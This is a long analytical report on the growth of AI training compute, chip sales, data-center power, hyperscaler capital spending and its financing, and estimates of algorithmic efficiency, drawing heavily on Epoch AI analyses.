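By the same formula, a six-month run and a 12-month run each accomplish only 6% less than a run at the 8.6-month limit. The six-month run uses 30% less chip time, so a developer that pays for its chips by the hour has a good reason to stop well short of the limit. Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of the calculation because developers can add new chips during a run. If they could also adopt better algorithms during a run, they would have less reason to delay the start, and longer runs would make sense.

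If training runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from 5× a year to 5/1.4 = 3.6×, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to 6.5. After five years, the largest run would be less than a fifth of the size the old trend predicts. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once. The total cost of a run would still rise 3.5× a year, but the value of the chips in use at one time would have to rise 3.5× a year as well, instead of 2.5×. Growth in training compute would therefore depend more on the supply of chips.

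### Chips sold and chips installed

Including the 6× surge of 2023 in a trend overstates how fast chip sales have grown since. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fitted one exponential to all sales since 2022 and got 3.3× a year, with a 90% range of 2.7× to 4.1×. One year at 6× and two at 2.5× give almost the same average (the cube root of 6 × 2.5 × 2.5 is 3.3), but sales didn't grow 3.3× in any of those years. After four years, a forecast at 3.3× a year would be three times as high as one at 2.5×.

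Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but it wasn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Several quarters of Rubin sales would help to distinguish a lasting slowdown from a lull.

If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, growth in the installed stock should slow towards the same rate. Sales were 13 million H100e in 2025, so they would reach 33 million in 2026. That would increase the stock from 20 million to 53 million, or 2.6×, compared with about 3× in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6× in a year.

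The same analysis found that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6×. The two numbers differ because H100e counts only a chip's peak arithmetic speed, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, while running a model also depends on memory and communication between chips. H100e is a reasonable unit for comparing stocks of chips, but it can understate growth in the AI work those chips can do.

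OpenAI reported a capacity of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts at the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Computing power per gigawatt therefore rose by about a third a year, close to the 40% annual improvement in energy efficiency that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives for AI hardware in general. The OpenAI totals probably exclude the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which might add 25%.

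### How long the leading labs can outgrow the industry

Even the largest known training run, Grok 4's, used a small part of the world's computing power. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 30% of that speed, as assumed in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Grok 4's training would occupy about 190,000 H100s for 100 days. That is 1% of the H100e sold by the end of 2025. The rest run finished models for users, belong to smaller developers, or do other work such as choosing what people see on Instagram.

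The leading labs have therefore grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated how long this could last. If two labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, held 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their own compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would grow by a factor of 4/3 a year. It would double in ln 2 / ln(4/3) = 2.4 years and reach 80% in 4.8 years.

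| Year | World's compute | Two labs' compute | Their share | Growth of everyone else's compute that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 2.6× |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 2.4× |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 2.1× |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 1.3× |

After that, the labs' compute can grow only as fast as the world total. Competition would probably slow it earlier, since by the fifth year everyone else's compute could grow only 1.3×. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and train frontier models of their own, so they are unlikely to stop buying chips. Including their AI labs and xAI in the calculation makes the time to reach the limit much shorter. You estimates that the top five developers together had somewhat less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If they had 45% and each quadrupled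 its compute every year, they would have all of the world's compute in under three years.

OpenAI and Anthropic's starting share of computing power depends on whether the total includes uninstalled chips. The two labs had at least 2.7 million H100e in use at the end of 2025. That was 14% of all H100e sold, but 17% of the installed total if installation takes three months and 23% if it takes six. Including uninstalled chips therefore overstates how much the labs' share can still grow. Starting from 14% instead of 23% adds about a year and three-quarters to the time the share takes to reach 80%.

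The growth rates matter even more. If the world's stock grows 2.5× a year while the two labs' computing power still quadruples, their share doubles in a year and a half. But OpenAI may grow more slowly than it did. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growing 2.5× a year in electrical power, or about 3.5× in computing power. If both labs grow 3.5× a year in computing power while the world's stock triples, their share takes four and a half years to double. Recent spending doesn't settle how fast the labs' computing power is growing. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's 3×, but the price of renting chips had risen by about 30% earlier in the year, so some of the extra money paid for higher prices.

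According to You's analysis, once the labs run out of room, growth of 4× a year would require total spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double annually from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. In You's view, this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

A training run can also grow within a lab, because its size depends on the lab's computing power, the run's share of that power, and the run's length. If the lab's computing power grows 4× a year and its runs get 1.4× longer each year, training compute can grow 5.6× a year with no change in the share. Once runs stop getting longer, the share must grow 1.25× a year for training compute to grow 5×. At that rate, a run that used 20% of a lab's chips would need all of them after a little over seven years. The growing share would constrain other uses much earlier, including the experiments researchers need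 to improve their algorithms.

### Power, construction and chip supply

If the world's stock tripled every year for five years, as in the calculation above, it would grow from 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 to 3.9 billion at the end of 2030. OpenAI got about 0.9 million H100e from each gigawatt. If that improved 40% a year, the 2030 stock would need roughly 800 gigawatts, compared with the United States' total generating capacity of about 1,200 gigawatts in 2024. If the stock grew 2.5× a year instead, it would still need about 325 gigawatts. AI used tens of gigawatts worldwide in July 2026, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

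Developers have announced a large part of that capacity but are building much less. US data center projects of all kinds totaled 241 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 93 a year earlier, according to Wood Mackenzie. Only a third of this was under active development, and developers announced half as much new capacity in the fourth quarter as in the third, partly because of queues for grid connections. Capacity under construction in North America's main markets fell from 6.4 to 6 gigawatts during 2025, according to figures from the property firm CBRE cited by Uptime Institute (2026). That count may miss much of the AI buildout, since some of the largest sites are outside those markets, in places such as Abilene, Texas, and New Carlisle, Indiana.

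The size of the largest data centers is fairly predictable for the next two years because they take so long to build. A gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years, so one that will reach a gigawatt in late 2028 should usually be under construction already and visible to satellites. The largest site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.5 million H100e. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI reviewed the sites that could plausibly take the record and concluded that the computing power of the largest site was unlikely to grow faster than the current 3.3× a year through 2028. However, companies can train one model across several sites, so this doesn't firmly limit the size of training runs.

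Larger projects take longer to plan and build. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between the decision to build and the finished model:

| Main constraint | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
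| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors who want to see a return before paying for the next expansion must then wait longer each time. OpenAI's stock of compute, measured in dollars, was growing about 2.2× a year and would reach $1 trillion around 2030 at that rate. Epoch AI expected the longer waits to push this back to about 2035.

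The slowdown has not appeared so far. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, which is faster growth than before. The 2025 analysis also expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than its currently expected date. The mechanism could still slow growth at larger scales, because a company that needs a new chip factory can't avoid the wait by using existing factories more fully.

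The main bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Epoch AI found that the supply of processors themselves was not the limit. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, even though Broadcom had doubled its quarterly shipments of computing power for Google to 2 million H100e. When demand exceeds supply, sales figures measure how fast manufacturers can expand more than how much computing power people want.

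### Whether growth can continue to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
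| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would need about 6 gigawatts, was likely to be feasible. Power would probably become the limit first, followed by chips. Latency is also a constraint, because a model has to process its training data partly in sequence, so beyond some point extra chips don't make training much faster.

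A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4. At 5× growth a year, training runs would reach that size in spring 2029. If runs had stopped getting longer in 2025 and training compute grew only 3.6× a year, they would still reach it in spring 2030. The estimate that about 100 million H100e would be available for one run in 2030 also looks cautious now, because at 2.5× annual growth in sales, cumulative sales will reach that number during 2027.

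Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extended the argument to investment, data and energy, and found that all these trends could continue to 2030. It named a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of a slowdown. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit for frontier labs.

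*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic and projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Progress that recently took six years would then take 20 to 25. The paper's estimates for individual training systems support the faster trend before the slowdown. The chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had a combined speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. Systems in 2024 reached about 10²⁰, and OpenAI's planned Abilene site would reach about 1.1 × 10²¹ in 2026. Combined speed therefore grows 3.5× a year. Training runs also lengthen by 1.4× a year, so training compute grows 4.9× a year.

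The two forecasts are compatible, because physical limits could allow rapid growth until 2030 even if companies stop paying for it. If spending on training stopped rising and chips kept improving at 1.49× a year, training compute would grow by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.7. That is about four times slower, the lower end of what *Slowdown After 2028* predicts.

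## Spending on data centers and training

"AI spending" can mean what the large cloud companies invest in data centers, what AI labs pay for compute, or what a single training run costs. All three are growing, but at quite different rates.

| Series | Recent figure | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of five large cloud companies | Nearly $500 billion in 2025 | 1.7× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | $16 billion in 2025 | 3× |
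| Anthropic's spending on compute | $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | 4× |
| Cost of a frontier training run | $500 million for Grok 4 in 2025 | 3.5× |

Adding these rows together would count the same chips more than once. A lab's compute bill is mostly rent paid to cloud companies, which bought the chips with their capex. The cost of a training run is one item in that bill.

The growth factor for spending on training runs is the least certain of the four. Epoch AI gives 3.5× a year on its dashboard but doesn't explain how it was derived. It also says its list of individual models shows spending on large training runs growing 2.4× a year. That list gives costs, in 2023 dollars, of $2 million for GPT-3, $40 million for GPT-4 and $500 million for Grok 4, which works out to 2.9× a year. Over five years, the cost grows by a factor of 80 at 2.4× a year and 525 at 3.5×.

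These costs include only the share of the hardware's price that corresponds to the part of its life a run uses. For a 100-day run on servers that last six years, that share would be about 5%, but the buyer has to pay the full price at the start. For a one-gigawatt data center, the full price is $38 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

### Capex year by year

The cloud companies with the largest data centers are known as hyperscalers. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives these annual totals:

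| Year | Capex | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | 1.35× |
| 2022 | $159 billion | 1.21× |
| 2023 | $154 billion | 0.97× |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 1.56× |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 1.73× |
| 2026, partly estimated | $777 billion | 1.87× |

Capex dipped in 2023 and its growth rate has risen every year since, so recent growth has been faster than exponential. Average growth is 1.7× a year measured from 2023 but only 1.4× measured from 2020. Epoch AI's trend of 70% a year starts with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, close to the bottom of the dip, so it describes the AI boom well but overstates growth over the decade as a whole.

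The totals also depend on the definition of capex. Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* gives a 2025 total of $411 billion, close to Vanguard's number. The higher figure of nearly $500 billion comes from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI used the companies' regulatory filings and added new finance leases, which are long contracts that accountants treat much like purchases. Some of the companies include these leases in the capex they report on earnings calls, and others don't.

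Not all of this money is for AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts Amazon's capex in the third quarter of 2026 at $78.7 billion, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capex that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters agree that spending will rise in 2027 but disagree about how fast it will grow. The market research firm TrendForce expects growth of 60% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The bank UBS expected 25%, according to Masoni's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (2026). Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* reports a consensus forecast that spending will double between 2026 and 2030.

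| Forecast | Companies | 2026 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS in July, via Masoni | Hyperscalers, probably the four below | $673 billion | 1.25× in 2027, 1.06× in 2028 |
| Company plans in October, via Fitzgerald | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | Higher in 2027 |
| Consensus, via Vanguard | Hyperscalers | $777 billion | $1.1–1.2 trillion a year, 2027–2030 |
| TrendForce in October, via EconoTimes | The same four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957 billion | Above $1.5 trillion in 2027 |
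| Consensus, via Apollo | Hyperscalers | About $1 trillion | About $2 trillion in 2030 |

TrendForce counts five companies that the October plans leave out, but that explains only part of the difference. In May, TrendForce (2026) forecast $830 billion for all nine companies, and its figures for the four American companies totaled $725 billion to $755 billion. That left at most $105 billion for the other five. Those five would have to spend at least $217 billion to account for the gap between $957 billion and the four companies' October plans. Different definitions of capex probably account for some of the rest.

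The two consensus figures for 2030 also differ by about $800 billion. Vanguard's yearly figures for 2026 to 2030 add up to $5.4 trillion, close to the $5.3 trillion that Goldman Sachs projected in June for four companies (investingLive, 2026). If spending instead grew 70% a year from $730 billion in 2026, the five-year total would be about $13.8 trillion. So analysts already assume that growth will slow from its pace of the past three years, most of them in 2027 or 2028.

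The forecasters' record gives some reason to doubt them. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast growth of 40% for 2026. TrendForce raised this to 79% in May, 98% in August and 106% in October. By October, the four companies' own plans for 2026 were at least 7% above UBS's July estimate. This looks like the repeated forecasts of a plateau in solar power, except that here the forecasters can point to a reason for one, the companies' shrinking supply of cash.

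Slower growth would still mean record spending. TrendForce forecasts that growth will fall from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027, but that the yearly increase will rise from about $490 billion to about $570 billion. UBS forecasts that the yearly increase will shrink from about $290 billion in 2026 to $170 billion in 2027 and $50 billion in 2028, which would still bring spending to a new high in 2028. Slower growth would affect chipmakers more than cloud companies, because chipmakers' revenue depends on each year's purchases.

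### Higher prices inflate the growth

Higher component prices accounted for some of the growth in spending in 2026. In May, Microsoft forecast capital expenditures of $190 billion, about 2.3 times the previous year's, and TrendForce attributed roughly $25 billion of that to the higher prices. Without that $25 billion, the forecast would have been 2.0 times the previous year's spending.

Memory chips are the main cause of the growth in capex. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put memory at 47% of cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total capex rising 50% between the two years. If capex in 2026 is set at 100, memory spending would rise from 47 to 102 in 2027, while all other spending would fall from 53 to 48. Memory would then account for more than all of the growth. A fall in other spending is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's later forecast that shipments of AI servers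 will rise almost 36% in 2027, so the 68% figure is somewhat doubtful. Companies may also be paying in advance for memory that arrives later.

In the same October forecast, AI server revenue rises from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion. If revenue grows 1.92× and shipments grow 1.36×, the average server costs 41% more. The new systems are more powerful, so that increase is not all inflation.

Computing power normally grows faster than spending because chips improve. Multiplying capex growth of 1.7× a year by the 1.49× annual improvement in chip performance per dollar gives 2.5×, which matches the growth in sales of computing power since 2024. TrendForce puts capex growth for 2026 at 2.06×. With the usual improvement in chips, sales of computing power should have grown 3.1×, but their growth stayed near 2.5×. A dollar of capex apparently bought about 21% more computing power than a year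 earlier, instead of the usual 49%. The comparison is rough because capex also pays for buildings and for chips that haven't arrived yet.

For labs that rent their chips, spending can grow faster than computing power. Rental prices rose 30% in 2026, so a lab that spends four times as much as it did before the rise gets only 3.1 times as much of the same computing.

### The ceiling set by world output

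Total AI capex of $1 trillion is almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US output, according to Epoch AI. The table shows what happens if capex grows 70% a year. It assumes world output of $110 trillion, growing 5% a year including inflation.

| Years from now | AI capex | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 trillion | 0.9% |
| 1 | $1.7 trillion | 1.5% |
| 3 | $4.9 trillion | 3.9% |
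| 5 | $14 trillion | 10% |
| 7 | $41 trillion | 27% |
| 10 | $202 trillion | 112% |

Investment of all kinds makes up roughly a quarter of world output. By the seventh year, AI spending would equal all of it, leaving nothing for housing, roads or other industries. Growth in AI spending has to slow before then, unless world output grows far faster.

The date of the slowdown depends only slightly on what share of world output investors would be willing to put into AI, which nobody knows. At these rates, capex reaches 5% of world output in three and a half years and 10% in five, so doubling the ceiling delays the slowdown by only 17 months. Even if world output grew 20% a year instead of 5%, which has never happened, capex would reach 10% of it in about seven years instead of five. Capex could keep growing 70% a year at a constant share of output only if output also grew 70% a year.

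S&P Global (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle accounted for 13% of all capex by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025. Analysts expect 52% by 2028. Because the share cannot exceed 100%, it could not double again from there, and the five companies' capex would soon have to grow at about the same rate as the whole index's.

### Who pays once the cash runs out

World output is large enough for capex to grow 70% a year for a few more years, but the companies' own cash is not. Epoch AI compared the five companies' capex with their operating cash flow, the cash that a business generates before it invests anything, by fitting an exponential to each from quarterly filings for the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex, this time without finance leases, grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. On these trends, capex overtakes operating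 cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That date moves a quarter earlier or later if the cash-flow fit starts earlier or allows for seasonal swings.

If capex keeps growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, capex would be 1.38 times operating cash flow one year after overtaking it and 1.91 times after two years. The companies would need outside money or savings to cover 28% of capex after one year and 48% after two.

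Results for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that capex began to exceed operating cash flow on time or early. Epoch AI's trends implied that this would happen at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027. But Fitzgerald found that free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, was already negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Over 12 months, the four largest companies had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier. A single quarter may not reflect the trend, and Google's was worse than usual because it paid a European fine and stocked up on chip systems for sale.

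Lenders and shareholders will now strongly influence when spending growth slows. S&P Global says such a cycle turns when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Investors bid for nearly five times the bonds on offer in February but less than twice the bonds on offer in July, according to figures from Apollo's chief economist quoted by Masoni.

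Saxena (2026) reported in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* that Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research expected four companies to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. The gap could easily be larger, since UBS's growth rates, among the lowest available, imply spending of $2.4 trillion from 2026 to 2028.

Some of the money goes from suppliers to customers and back. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic from 2023 to 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and rents it computing power. Amazon has also opened a credit line for Anthropic, which becomes available as Amazon delivers more computing power.

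Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, helps finance Anthropic by backing another company's debt rather than lending to Anthropic itself. According to Epoch AI, that company borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chip systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the systems sold, and it covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The largest backed portion pays 5.75% interest, while the unbacked portion pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid after the others.

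Such guarantees let capital spending exceed cash flow for longer, but they also link the companies' financial risks. If AI revenue disappointed, Broadcom could lose sales and have to pay on its guarantee at the same time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress was becoming more likely to spread. The Bank estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. It also thinks that AI investment may be pushing up global interest rates, which would make the investment more expensive to finance.

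Revenue may be growing fast enough to pay for this spending. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026), much faster than capex. Sacra reports that Anthropic generated $6.6 billion of operating cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. In the third quarter, its revenue was 1.72 times what it spent on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter, mainly because it had to buy expensive short-term capacity.

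Epoch AI also notes that investors arranged much of Anthropic's nearly $50 billion of debt before its revenue rose sharply. This is good evidence that a lack of financing won't stop the leading labs in the near term. It is weaker evidence that the labs can borrow on their own credit, because of the $34.5 billion for chips, lenders provided only $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support.

Revenue can cover capex over the life of the equipment and buildings it pays for. Google puts about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest into data centers. If $1 trillion were divided the same way and the buildings lasted 20 years, it would cost about $126 billion a year. After six years of spending $1 trillion a year, the yearly cost would reach about $750 billion, seven times the two labs' combined revenue in August. If their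 revenue doubled every year, it would reach that level in under three years, though they also have other costs. Advertising and other cloud customers would cover part of the cost too. Flat spending of $1 trillion a year therefore looks affordable if AI revenue keeps growing at even half its recent pace. But if capex keeps growing 70% a year, the yearly cost will eventually grow that fast too, and revenue will have to keep up.

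## Algorithmic efficiency and the falling price of a given capability

Developers also get more out of each chip because they keep finding better training methods and data. Algorithmic efficiency measures this improvement. If it grows 3× a year, a result that takes 900 units of compute this year will take 300 next year and 100 the year after.

Researchers can't observe this gain directly, so they compare models from different years, work out how much of the improvement extra compute explains, and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of output growth that extra labor and capital don't explain. Any mistakes in the compute estimates also distort the share credited to better methods.

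### Reading a growth rate off a scaling law

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's error from the compute that went into training it. For language models, the error is usually the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word of a text. No model can predict text perfectly, so part of the loss never goes away. The rest falls as a power of compute. With a time term added, the law becomes

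loss = E + B × (C × g^t)^(−α)

where C is training compute, t is the number of years since a base year, E is the part of the loss that never goes away, and B and α are constants. The formula treats each year of better methods as if it multiplied compute by g, which is the growth factor of algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose that ten times as much compute cuts the removable loss by 20%, and that a model trained a year later with the same compute has 10% less removable loss. To get that 10% reduction from compute alone, a developer would need 10^(ln 0.9 / ln 0.8) = 10^0.47, or about 3 times as much compute. Efficiency therefore grows about 3× a year, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 7.6 months.

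The result is sensitive to errors in either estimate because it depends on their ratio. If ten times the compute cut the loss by 15% instead of 20%, the growth factor would be 4.4×, and at 25% it would be 2.3×. The two effects are also hard to separate, because newer models have mostly used more compute.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked the least compute that networks needed to match the image-recognition accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The compute required fell 44-fold by 2019, or 1.7× a year. They warned that this may strongly understate progress, because the measurement starts only once somebody has achieved the result, and methods from before AlexNet might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to match it.

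*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fitted scaling laws with a time term to hundreds of language models. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, which later writers often round to 3.

### Why later estimates range from 3× to 20×

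Anson Ho has since collected newer estimates in the Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. They include estimates by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, by Scher, and by Ho with another group of colleagues.

| Estimate | Growth factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), with updated data | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
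| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher (2025), overall judgment | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's best guess in the essay | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Ho's best guess is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model. Developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training, so nobody can estimate that part well.

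Direct comparisons need few assumptions but can give absurd results over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The statistical models avoid such outliers by falsely assuming that all labs have equally good methods at any time. According to Ho, Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could reduce the growth rate to as little as a ninth of the estimate in one of Ho's own papers.

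Ho still thinks efficiency grows severalfold each year, because different methods of estimating the growth agree on that much. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experiments can separate the causes better than historical data can. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Together they gave a 7.9× gain over an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so the improvements partly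 overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues' total came to less than 100×, even with generous allowances for changes they didn't test, such as better data. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000× for 2012 to 2023. To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9× at a weak level of performance to 29× at a stronger one. They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical training budget in 2023.

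| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. A gain of 3,360× over 11 years is 2.1× a year, and 22,000× over the same period would be 2.5× a year, so the annual rates differ less than the totals do.

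A new design's advantage over an old one can grow without any further invention. Suppose the removable loss falls as C^(−α) for the old design and as C^(−β) for the new one, with β larger. To match the old design trained with compute C, the new one needs compute proportional to C^(α/β), so its advantage, the ratio of the two, grows as C^(1 − α/β). Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute grows 4.1× a year and find that the advantage of a fixed modern design over the LSTM then grows 63% a year. This implies an exponent of about 0.35, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage 2.2 times as large.

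The fixed design in that calculation is a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only part of the network for each word. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about 2×, so its efficiency relative to that transformer grows 0% a year. Both growth rates describe the same models, so any claim that efficiency is growing exponentially should include the older model used as the reference. A high rate relative to a model from 2012 doesn't imply any gain relative to today's.

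The rate also depends on the developer's compute budget. According to Gundlach and colleagues, efficiency at 10¹⁶ FLOP may have improved only 20× over the whole decade, less than the 32× that Moore's law gives for hardware over ten years. Only developers with very large budgets got the gains in the thousands.

If this is right, measured efficiency depends partly on compute. With an exponent of 0.35, compute growth of 5× a year contributes about 1.75× a year to efficiency growth. If compute grew only 1.49× a year, as it would with flat spending and improving chips, the contribution would be 1.15×. Forecasts of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, would be too high if they slowed the growth of physical compute but left efficiency growth unchanged.

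Ho and colleagues had considered this kind of progress in 2024 and left it out. When they allowed the exponents to change over time, the fitted changes were tiny, and a model with only this kind of progress predicted no better than one with no progress. They may have been unable to detect it, though, because compute in their data rose over time.

The experimental evidence relies on extrapolation from small models. The largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling comparison had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and they extrapolated the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference in exponents by 25% in either direction. But their work stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement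 learning and reasoning. It is good evidence against a single efficiency multiplier, but provides much weaker support for any particular rate.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the finding conclusive, which seems too strong, but its illustration is useful. In it, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 1,000 and T is 100, capability is 10,000. Improving the algorithms tenfold leaves capability at 10,000, while doubling compute quadruples it to 40,000.

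The same paper offers another explanation of the history. Labs may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. If compute had stayed flat, they might have looked for methods that help small models instead. If so, a slowdown in compute would hurt efficiency less than the extrapolation implies.

### Better data

Much of the gain may come from data rather than from algorithms in the usual sense. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever compute doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining seven model designs with seven public text datasets, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

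Newer data reduced the compute needed by 12×, and newer designs reduced it by 3.7×. Together they reduced it by about 15× over six years (1.57× a year), a third of the 44× from multiplying the two gains. Estimating progress from the separate gains would have overstated it, as with Gundlach and colleagues' small models.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly matters. Many design changes keep large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs. Careful data filtering may also help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything. And most of the collections are drawn from the same scrapes of the web, so this kind of progress uses up a finite stock of data unless synthetic data (text that models generate) can extend it.

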